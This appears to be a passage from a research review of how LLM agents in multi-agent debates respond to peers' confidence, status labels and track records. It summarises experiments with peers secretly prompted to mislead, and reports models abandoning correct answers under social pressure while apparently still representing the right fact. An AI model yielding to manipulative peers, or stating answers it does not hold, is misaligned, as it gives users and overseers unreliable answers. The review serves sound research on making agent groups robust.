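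A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When the model also described its confidence in one of three phrases, and surer answers got more weight in the vote, accuracy was 75.3%. With confidence scores from 0 to 10 instead of phrases, it was 78.3%.

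Weighting votes by confidence can improve the result only if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. The 5-point gain therefore suggests that even badly calibrated stated confidence can help a listener choose between copies of a model. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the prompt used for the simple vote did not ask about confidence, which could account for part of the gain. The 16 answers were also independent, so no copy had seen another's answer or stated confidence.

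## Whether agents yield to confident peers

Stated confidence sometimes helps to pick the better of two answers from the same model, so an agent could have good reason to yield to a more confident peer. But it is hard to tell whether agents yield because of the confidence, since the peer's message also makes the agent reconsider the question, shows it a different answer, and often includes an argument. Any of these could change the agent's answer even if the peer's confidence had no effect.

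### Peers that name an answer

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested whether models change their answers more often when more of their peers take a position. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read messages from six simulated peers, and answered again. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2,500 questions came from seven datasets.

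In this experiment, a peer "commits" if its message names an option, so both "I would go with (B)" and the more hesitant "I am leaning toward (B)" count as commitments. Uncommitted peers wrote things like "I am not sure about this one" or "I cannot decide". The experiment therefore mainly compared peers that offered an answer with peers that didn't, and did not compare a firm "B" with a tentative "B".

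The models changed 25.3% of their answers when no peer committed to an answer and 34.9% when all six did, so the rate with no committed peers was already nearly three-quarters of the rate with six. Qwen's rate rose from 7.4% to 31.4% between these two conditions, while Llama's fell from 44.0% to 39.4%.

Peers' doubt had a clearer effect on the models' own stated confidence. That confidence fell by 2.9 points on a ten-point scale when all six peers were unsure, but by only 0.3 points when all six named an answer. The larger drop may be sensible, since six unsure peers suggest that a question is hard.

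The committed peers were evenly split between right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether commitment does more harm or good. Qu and colleagues measured harmful and beneficial revision in a separate experiment, where all six peers committed and only their answers varied.

| Answers from the six peers | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|
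| Three right, three wrong in different ways | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All six right | not applicable | 51.5% |
| All six wrong in the same way | 62.9% | not applicable |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous peers raised harmful revision by 47 points more than a mixed group did, but beneficial revision by only 19. However, three members of the mixed group already supported the right answer, and no wrong answer had more than one supporter, so unanimity on a wrong answer was a bigger change than unanimity on the right one. The researchers also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

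The size of the gap also depends on the model. With unanimous peers, Qwen almost always revised its answer, at rates of 95.5% for harmful revisions and 98.2% for beneficial ones. Gemma rarely did, at 18.4% and 5.0%.

Asking the models to think step by step made them more stubborn in general. Harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but beneficial revision under unanimous right peers also fell, from 52.7% to 32.5%. (These figures include trials in which one peer had a senior job title.)

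### The listener's own confidence

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, studied a simpler case with one peer. They asked GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then told it that a peer had chosen a particular option and asked again.

The model changed its answer most often when its "self-confidence" was low and its "perceived confidence" in the peer was high. Self-confidence is the probability the model gave to its own first answer. Perceived confidence is the probability it had given to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. It therefore measures how plausible the model already found that answer, not how sure the peer sounded, which did not vary in this part of the study.

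The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose the model's second-ranked option, 29% when the peer chose the model's last-ranked option, and 3% when the peer agreed.

A short calculation shows why the second-ranked option should be more persuasive. Suppose a model gives probability $p_{own}$ to its own answer and $p_{peer}$ to the peer's. If the peer's message multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against the model's own by a factor $k$, the model switches between the two when

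$$k > \frac{p_{own}}{p_{peer}}$$

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and a peer's answer 40%, the peer's message must multiply the odds of the peer's answer over the model's own by more than 1.25 to change the model's answer. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, it must multiply those odds by more than 18. A peer could therefore shift the odds by the same factor every time and still change far more answers when the model is undecided.

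The two kinds of confidence are also hard to separate, because the listener's probabilities can't add up to more than 100% and its first choice is by definition at least as likely as the peer's answer. If the peer's answer has a probability of 40%, the listener's own answer must have between 40% and 60%.

Other research suggests that whether a model yields depends partly on the listener. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that began with lower stated confidence were more likely to give way under repeated persuasion. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) paired different models and found that results depended more on the listener than on the peer. Models' susceptibility as listeners had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for their persuasiveness as peers.

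### Sentences that express confidence or doubt

An experiment that involved no peer agents gives more direct evidence that confident words affect models. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let a model reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model could then reason further before it answered the question itself or called a tool for help.

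The question and the reasoning before the inserted sentence were identical, so any systematic difference must come from the sentence. Nine Qwen, Gemma and GLM models, each tested on two sets of questions, used tools to get help more often after the expression of doubt in all 18 combinations, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

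The sentences had little connection to what the models could do. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change in behaviour as appropriate if the model sought help with a question it had failed on its own, or stopped seeking help with one it had solved. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, only about 2 percentage points better than chance.

Models can therefore respond strongly to a statement of confidence without checking whether it is justified. But the statement appeared as the model's own thought, and the model was deciding whether to use a tool. The model might give less weight to the same words from another agent, especially one that disagreed with it.

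### A wrong answer without a speaker

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) argues that most of what researchers call conformity in language models doesn't require a peer. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a model that several people chose B. This both presents other people's opinions and repeats the answer B, so if the model switches to B, either could be the reason.

Hu and Qu tested the effect of the text alone, without attributing it to anyone. A model first answered a question, then read "The answer is B" six times under a heading that said only that this text had appeared before its final answer. Of the wrong options, B was the one the model had considered most likely. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, on seven datasets.

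| What the model read before answering again | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people, in conversational phrases | 66.8% |
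| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The 66.5% is the speaker-free floor, the rate of harmful revision caused by showing a wrong answer that is attributed to nobody. With this floor, an experimenter can divide the harmful revision seen with a speaker into three parts:

$$H_{speaker} = H_{re\text{-}ask} + (H_{floor} - H_{re\text{-}ask}) + (H_{speaker} - H_{floor})$$

For the expert panel, being asked again accounts for 10.3 points, the repeated answer for 56.2, and attributing it to experts for 12.9. Attributing the answer to numbered people made it less persuasive, by 9.1 points on average. Without the floor condition, which repeats the answer but attributes it to no one, an experimenter would have compared 57.4% with 10.3% and credited the people with the 47-point difference.

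Naming people raised harmful revision by 6.5 points in Gemma and 9.2 points in Llama, but lowered it in the other four models, including by 31 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The expert panel raised harmful revision in all six. But when two of the models gave free responses without seeing the answer options, the panel added only 2.1 points to a floor of 75.4%.

The rate without a speaker casts doubt on Qu and colleagues' earlier result that unanimous wrong peers changed 62.9% of right answers. They had picked the wrong answer at random, and when Hu and Qu did the same without a speaker, the rate was 60.7%. Hu and Qu tested slightly more models, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the six peers may have contributed very little beyond the text of their answers.

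Confidence could still explain some of the 66.5% floor. Hu and Qu removed the speaker but kept the firm wording, and "The answer is B" is a confident statement even when no one is named as its source. They also found that models respond to how the text is described. In a test of two models on two datasets, bare assertions changed 97% of right answers, while the same assertions labelled as an unrelated random string changed 52%.

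Another comparison suggests that firmer wording does not always persuade more. The rate of harmful revision was 55.1% when named people stated the answer flatly and 66.8% when they used phrases such as "I'm fairly sure the answer is X" and "I think it's X". But the hedged messages were also more varied and were described as a discussion, so the difference can't be attributed to hedging alone.

The floor also includes some changes unrelated to adopting the repeated answer. When all six lines gave the right answer, 25.7% of the models' right answers became wrong, compared with 10.3% when the models were only asked to double-check. The strange repeated text may have disrupted the models' answers or led them to treat the repeated answer as suspect. In the two models that Hu and Qu tested with a single line without a speaker, that line changed 91.6% of right answers, compared with 74.7% for six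 such lines and 51.3% for one named speaker.

When models did abandon a right answer, their token probabilities suggested that they were sure of the new one. They gave it an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 before the change. Even if an agent in the next round could see these probabilities, it would get no warning from them that the revised answer was wrong.

The models' initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Even when a model had given the right answer more than 99% probability, it changed its answer at least half the time after seeing a wrong answer repeated. This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' finding that confident listeners resist, but in that study the model saw only one peer's answer. Six repetitions may overwhelm even a confident model.

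### Reconsidering, conforming and being persuaded

In a real debate, an agent reads answers that other agents actually gave, some right and some wrong. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied this with groups of five GPT-4o agents answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They focused on 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

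Starting from the same first answer, each agent answered again in three separate conditions. In the first, it saw only its own answer and a request to reconsider. In the second, it also saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning too. The researchers then sorted the changes:

- Reconsideration means that the agent changed its answer without seeing its peers.
- Strict conformity means that the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers.
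- Reasoning-only adoption means that the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the peers' reasoning.

| Source of the change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

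When agents reconsidered their answers without peers, they changed 37% of them. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they changed 960, or 29.3%, to match a peer when they saw their peers' answers. That share is still substantial, but smaller than the 46.9% of all answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers.

Some of the 960 cases may be due to chance, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and an agent that kept its answer then might have changed it on a second attempt. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

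Conformity did slightly more good than harm here, unlike in Qu and colleagues' experiment. About half of the agents that kept a wrong answer when reconsidering had no peer with the right answer to adopt. Of the initially wrong agents, Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at those with at least one correct peer, and they adjusted for how many peers agreed with each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of these wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of the initially right agents switched to a wrong one.

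The agents never saw one another's confidence scores, so none of this required a confident peer. The scores would have done little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all 24,500 first answers, the agents stated an average confidence of 99.45% when they were right and 97.20% when they were wrong. They were right about 75% of the time, so they were overconfident by roughly 24 percentage points.

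In a further test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus each saw three anonymous peers choose the same wrong answer while a fourth chose the right one. GPT-4o abandoned 5.1% of its right answers and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%. The models had been less confident in these answers than in the right answers they kept, by 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations respectively, which are large differences.

These rates are far below Hu and Qu's, perhaps because the models were more capable and had one peer supporting them. The test also included many questions on which the models had no reason to change their answers. The rates are closer to Basta and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Luna changed only 7% of its correct answers when a user disputed them. The speaker-free floor may therefore be much lower in the best current models.

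### Assertion compared with argument

Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing confident wording. They gave a model a question, presented the right answer as the model's own previous answer, and showed it one peer's wrong answer. The peer gave the wrong answer either alone or with one of three additions: an assertion that it was correct, general text that did not help solve the problem, or a plausible but mistaken argument.

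| Peer's message | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Asserting that the answer was correct had almost no effect on GPT-4o (an estimated 0.4 points, 95% interval −5.8 to 6.4), but the difference for Qwen3-Plus was 14.4 points. If the interval for Qwen3-Plus was about as wide as GPT-4o's, its result is unlikely to be due to chance and is some of the best evidence that assertive wording can sway an agent. But the experiment compared an assertion with a bare answer, which is already fairly confident. A comparison with an openly hesitant peer might have shown a larger effect.

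Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages don't describe ordinary debates, and comparing GPT-4o's rates with the other models' is unfair. The answer assigned to GPT-4o matched its real first answer only about half the time.

A plausible wrong argument was the most effective message for all three models. In Trouche and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, no one who had the right answer switched after reading an argument for the wrong one. Those people had worked out a short logic puzzle and could check the argument against their own solution. A model may have reached its answer less securely, and in this experiment it often hadn't chosen the answer it was assigned.

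Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effects of answers and reasoning more precisely. They took debates in which an agent disagreed with at least one peer and removed either the peers' final answers or the reasoning that led to them. They measured how far each version moved the agent's preference from its own answer towards the peer's, compared with reading no peer responses.

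In Qwen3.5 9B, the peer's answer alone moved the agent's preference toward that answer by 0.59 logits (units of log-odds), and the reasoning alone moved it by 1.31. These shifts multiply the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8 and 3.7. By the rule above, an agent that saw only the answer would typically switch to it if its own answer had been less than 1.8 times as likely as the peer's. With only the reasoning, the threshold would be 3.7 times. These are averages, and some messages will be far more persuasive than others.

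Reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined in Qwen and 60% in Gemma 4 E4B. The two effects are not fully separated, because an argument often makes its conclusion obvious even without the last line. The argument may also contain confident phrases, which the experiment did not remove separately.

The agents seemed to absorb their peers' arguments before writing any of their own. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were going to change their answers and made them choose immediately. Qwen chose its eventual new answer 65.4% of the time when it had read its peers but written nothing, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer without seeing peers. The reasoning an agent writes after reading a confident peer may therefore justify a choice it has already made.

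A message's apparent author also affects how much influence it has. Batra and colleagues found that the same text influenced an agent more when they labelled it as the agent's own, and that a peer's stated track record mattered more than professional status.

### Yielding while keeping the original premise

An agent that adopts its peers' answer may still hold information that supports its original answer. Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such information in *Silent Dissent*, using questions that depend on an unstated fact. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model must first identify the country as Spain. If its peers all answer "Rome" and the model agrees, the researchers can check whether it still represents Spain internally.

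The researchers used only facts that a model knew, and had three scripted peers give the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5 4B gave in 8% of the time, Gemma 4 E4B 25%, Qwen3.6 27B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 90%. The researchers then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a network's activations which words it is ready to produce, to check how often the original unstated place was among the top 100 words, compared with an unrelated place.

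| Model | Advantage of the original place after yielding | The same, with the agent's first answer hidden | Gave in with first answer visible | Gave in with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85 points | 43 points | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 points | 29 points | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24 points | 37 points | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 points | 25 points | 90% | 71% |

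Three of the four models clearly still represented the original place after they yielded, and all four did when the researchers hid their first answers. The models must therefore have been able to work out the place again from the question, without reading it from their earlier answers.

An agent can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid. To test whether the information still had any influence, Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for the original place in agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5 4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. The figures were 19% and 9% in Qwen3.6 27B, a less certain difference, and the intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. So at least in the smaller Qwen model, agents that joined the majority still held information that could bring back the right answer.

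Hiding an agent's first answer from it also changed how often it gave in, from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5 4B. An agent's apparent resistance to its peers can therefore depend heavily on whether it can see that answer, and a designer may have decided this for unrelated reasons.

### Isolating the effect of confidence

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) contains a design for testing whether confidence itself sways an agent. The agent gives an estimate as a percentage, then reads another participant's estimate. That participant's number is the same in every version, but the participant may state it neutrally, add "I'm certain about this one", or admit to "just guessing". A longer neutral message controls for the extra words, and a version without a peer measures how much the agent's estimate drifts when it merely reconsiders.

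Numerical estimates can reveal partial influence. An agent that moves from 40% to 50% after reading "80%" has gone a quarter of the way towards its peer, while a multiple-choice test might record no change. However, the confident and hesitant versions also describe the participant as seeming "highly confident" or "quite unsure", so an effect could come from the participant's own words or from the description.

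The design would also need a speaker-free version to answer Hu and Qu's objection. A full experiment could use these conditions, with the same question and the same proposed answer throughout:

1. The agent answers again without any new information.
2. It reads the proposed answer without a speaker, in firm wording or in hesitant wording of similar length.
3. It reads the same two messages from a peer.
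4. It reads the answer from a peer with a stated confidence of, say, 95% or 55%, and no other change.

The difference between firm and hesitant messages from a peer measures the total effect of confident wording. To find how much of it depends on there being a peer, the researcher subtracts the same difference without a speaker:

$$(H_{peer,\,firm} - H_{peer,\,hesitant}) - (H_{text,\,firm} - H_{text,\,hesitant})$$

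Suppose an agent makes harmful revisions in 60% of cases when a peer sounds confident and 45% when the peer sounds hesitant, and that the rates are 58% and 46% when the same sentences appear without a speaker. Confident wording then adds 15 points with a peer and 12 without one, so the agent would be responding mostly to the confident text and only slightly to the speaker's confidence.

The experiment should include peer messages with right answers as well as wrong ones, because an agent that follows every confident message will look gullible if tested only on wrong answers and open to correction if tested only on right ones. The messages should leave out arguments at first, since these can easily outweigh the effect of wording. The request to answer again and the visibility of the agent's first answer should stay the same in all conditions, because each can change the results by itself.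 Some agents should not be asked how sure they are, because *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* suggests that putting confidence into words may expose and amplify a model's doubts.

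## Whether confidence earns an agent lasting standing

An agent that adopts a confident peer's answer has deferred to that peer once. If the peer had status, the agent would also be more inclined to believe the peer's next answer, even a bare one. Human groups seem to grant overconfident members some status of this kind. Agents would do the same only if trust carried over from one decision to the next and the peer's confidence had earned it.

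### Expectation states theory

The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed expectation states theory to explain why groups of apparent equals soon become unequal. As Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, describes it, a few members come to dominate the discussion, and they often differ from the others in gender, race or occupation even when these have no bearing on the task. The theory explains this in four steps:

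1. Members notice status characteristics, which are socially recognised traits such as a job title or education.
2. From these traits they form performance expectations, or guesses about how useful each person's contributions will be.
3. They give the people they expect more from more chances to speak, judge their suggestions more kindly and give way to them more often.
4. Those people then speak up more, and more assertively, which seems to confirm what everyone expected.

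In this theory, high expectations produce confidence, but confidence can also raise expectations. Members revise what they expect of one another based on behavior, reputation, rewards and feedback on performance. A confident newcomer without impressive credentials could therefore rise in the group, and a member with a poor record could lose standing.

Berger and his colleagues tested the first steps in 1972 with pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel. They told each person that one member of the pair was an officer and the other was enlisted. Each pair judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, learned each other's choices, and chose again. The black and white areas were nearly equal, so there was little evidence for either answer. Rank affected how often people deferred to their partner, although it has no logical connection to judging rectangles.

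### Assigning rank to a model

Barkett adapted this experiment for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two models read the same film review and separately rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings, and could revise its own. In the unequal pairs, the prompts made one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

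| Pair | Assigned ranks | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 76% | 75% |
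| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |

Between identical models, rank created a gap of 35 percentage points in how often they deferred. The junior copy deferred 15 points more often than a copy of equal rank, and the senior copy 18 points less often. In the mixed pairs, making the stronger model senior led it to defer less often but did not lead the weaker model to defer more. Making the weaker model senior had almost no effect.

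Barkett concludes that ability outweighs rank and suggests that the models may implicitly sense which of them is more capable, but the evidence for this is weak. In mixed pairs of equal rank, GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred far more often (78%) than GPT-4.1 nano did with a copy of itself (44%). But GPT-4.1 nano deferred almost as often to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo (76%), which its greater ability can't explain. The models also had little basis for judging each other's ability, since the introductions didn't name the partner's model and each saw only one number from the other.

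A simpler explanation is that a model can move towards its partner only if their ratings differ. Copies of one model probably give the same rating more often than two different models do. If the copies had agreed on about 43% of reviews and the mixed pairs on none, the gap between 43% and 76% would appear even if every model was equally willing to yield. The thesis doesn't report how often the ratings matched. The reversal may have failed because GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored rank, since it deferred between 74% and 78% of the time whatever its rank.

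An earlier pilot that used only credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, produced a gap of 6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The large effect appeared after Barkett added an instruction to the prompts about whose judgement "takes precedence". A model can follow that instruction without assessing its partner's competence.

### Expertise, length and style without a title

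In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a deciding agent reads answers and short justifications from five peers, then gives the final answer. Some of the peers have secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong option. None of the agents has a title, so any impression of expertise has to come from the messages.

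Ko and colleagues varied expertise by changing the size of the model used for the misleading peers. The deciding agents and their peers were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right when three of its five peers argued for the wrong answer.

| Task | 7B agent, misled by 7B peers | 7B agent, misled by 14B peers | 14B agent, misled by 7B peers | 14B agent, misled by 14B peers |
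|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite social stereotypes | 75% | 70% | 79% | 69% |
| Academic questions | 30% | 23% | 37% | 31% |
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | 46% | 28% | 39% | 9% |
| Choosing the right tool | 69% | 61% | 66% | 59% |

The larger model misled both agents more on every task. Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the agents may have been persuaded by the arguments alone, since a larger model can write a more convincing case for a wrong answer. GPT-4o is more capable than the 14B Qwen model but misled both Qwen agents less on academic questions. The researchers suspect that models from the same family find each other's style more persuasive.

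In the experiment on length, one misleading peer justified its answer in three paragraphs instead of one sentence, which resembles the talkativeness that made students in Anderson and Kilduff's groups look smart. The longer justification had a large effect only on the 14B agent, and only on stereotype questions where the text gave the answer. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 72% on gender and from 91% to 81% on race. On academic and tool questions, neither agent lost more than 3 points. The longer messages, about 250 words instead of 55 on those stereotype questions, also had room for more arguments, so length alone may not have caused even the larger drops.

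In the last experiment, three misleading peers presented themselves as credible experts, stressed logic and evidence, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made the 7B agent consistently worse. The 14B agent lost accuracy on academic questions when peers stressed credibility or logic. All three styles also lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points, on stereotype questions when the text didn't give the answer, but none did when the text gave it. The comparison is weak evidence about confidence, because even the "neutral" peers were told to be persuasive. In one prompt, they were told to give an argument that sounded "confident, logical, and impossible to doubt".

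The agent in these experiments answered each question separately, with no memory of its peers, so influencing it on one question gave a peer no advantage on the next.

### Who the model believes it is hearing

Labels can change a peer's influence even when the message stays the same. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines and answering science questions. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the peers by group.

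| How the groups differed | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary colour, blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The arbitrary colours produced the largest drop, although they were unrelated to anyone's competence. The same pattern is stronger in people. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues used as their template, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the others belonged to the person's own group and fell to 8% when they belonged to another group.

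The presence of one correct peer did not reliably reduce conformity to a wrong majority. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer came from the other group. A correct answer from a peer labeled as an outsider can therefore push a model toward the wrong majority.

Labels that did suggest reliability had a larger effect than group membership. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it was labelled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when it was labelled as lacking that credential. In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, models that started with the right answer lost slightly more confidence when several of the peers backing a wrong answer had authority labels than when only one did.

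When the models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. Most of the group effects also became too small to distinguish from chance, but a small effect of the colours remained.

### Learned status or obedience to the prompt

These results may mean that models have learned from human writing to give some speakers more credit, as people do. Or models may simply respond to whatever description of a speaker the prompt contains, in which case the speaker gains no standing that outlasts the prompt.

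The second reading fits Barkett's experiment better, since the large effect came with an explicit statement of whose judgement counted. The first fits the colour experiment better, because the models reproduced a human bias against the green group when the prompt had made that bias possible but had not told them to distrust the group.

People also respond to labels, so doing so does not by itself separate models from people. Berger's airmen yielded to rank that they had not seen anyone earn. Among people, status also carries over to unrelated tasks. Barkett argues that models lack this tendency, but the experiment couldn't test that because the assigned expertise was in the task the models were doing, rating the sentiment of reviews. A fair test would give a model a rank irrelevant to the task, as in Berger's study, and leave out any instruction about whom to follow.

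On either reading, the experimenter assigned the standing. No agent in these studies gained it by how it behaved.

### Standing earned over several tasks

An experimenter could test whether confidence earns standing by having an agent work through several tasks with two equally accurate peers, one that always sounds sure and one that hedges. Both peers would then give conflicting answers to a new question, without expressing any confidence or doubt. If the agent sided with the formerly confident peer more than half the time, confidence would have earned that peer some standing. The experimenter could then reveal both peers' track records and repeat the test, as Kennedy, Anderson and Moore did with people. The studies of agents that remember their peers vary the peers' reliability instead of their confidence, so they cover only part of this design.

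*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Four agents play a series of escape-room games in which each knows the answer to one of four puzzles. An agent can pay a coin to check another puzzle, or rely on its teammates' endorsements and propose the full password. An agent that proposes a wrong password dies, and if no agent proposes a password, a random agent dies. Three agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script that determines when it is wrong.

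Chen measured trust by how seldom the agents paid to check, compared with copies that remembered nothing from earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | With memory, D wrong in the first game | Share of checks aimed at D: without memory, then after its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24%, 25% |
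| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7%, 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3%, 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26%, 22% |

Four of the six models checked far less once they had a history of success, but this mostly reflected trust in the team as a whole. Opus's checks on D, estimated from the shares, fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, less than a third of its total drop. The rest came from checking its own copies less often.

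The effect of D's errors is better evidence about an individual's standing. After one early error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D. Opus checked the whole team more, and Sonnet checked no more than it did with a reliable D. When D failed only after three good games, both Claude models increased their checks, Opus from 1.3 to 2.5 and Sonnet from 2.2 to 2.9. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, but 24% after two that were far apart.

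Agents can therefore lose standing by being wrong, and some models penalize the teammate that made the error. The differences between models are uncertain because each model had only five runs with the reliable teammate and ten with each pattern of failure. D never said how sure it was, so the experiment didn't test whether a confident error would have lowered its standing more than a hesitant one.

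Smaller models may fail to use a peer's record even when they can see it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. After training the models to answer correctly, the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on the test question. A model that trusted the record should have followed the wrong peer. When peers showed their reasoning, accuracy on one set of maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% for Qwen and 83.8% for Llama, so the models were mostly judging the current answers.

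Zhou and colleagues define the history as past questions and responses, with no indication of which responses were correct. The models therefore had to work out which peers had been reliable, which is harder than remembering an exposed error. They did better when they assessed the peers before seeing the new question. In untrained Qwen, this raised accuracy on the maths problems from 56.7% to 67.6%.

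A designer can also store reputations outside the models. In Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, six agents each held one passage, and only two passages contained evidence for the answer. A selection algorithm learned over 40 questions which peers were worth consulting. On 40 new questions, keeping this memory raised the share of consultations that went to another agent with evidence, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3 32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. The useful peers gained lasting influence through a program that scored each consultation against the correct answers, so the models didn't need to form opinions of one another. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) presents a framework for repeated negotiations in which the agents themselves assess their counterparts after each game and carry the resulting trust into the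 next.

### Records from a shared network

Two papers studied how agents interact over time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) covers 12 days from 28 January 2026 and reports that attention was extremely unequal and a hierarchy formed quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from prominent agents. It found that the early concentration of attention soon faded and no stable group of leaders emerged.

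The two findings are compatible, because attention can be very unequal on any given day even if the agents who receive most of it change from day to day. Only lasting prominence would resemble status, and the daily rankings are evidence against the idea that any agent had it.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that an agent's follower count correlated more closely with its karma, a running score of other users' approval (r = 0.43), than with how much it posted (r = 0.25). The paper takes this as a sign that agents reward useful contributions more than activity. But having more followers could also raise an agent's karma, since more readers can approve of its posts. None of the three papers measured how confident the agents sounded or whether they were right, so it isn't yet clear whether confidence brought any agent on the network a following.

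## How miscalibrated confidence distorts a group's answer

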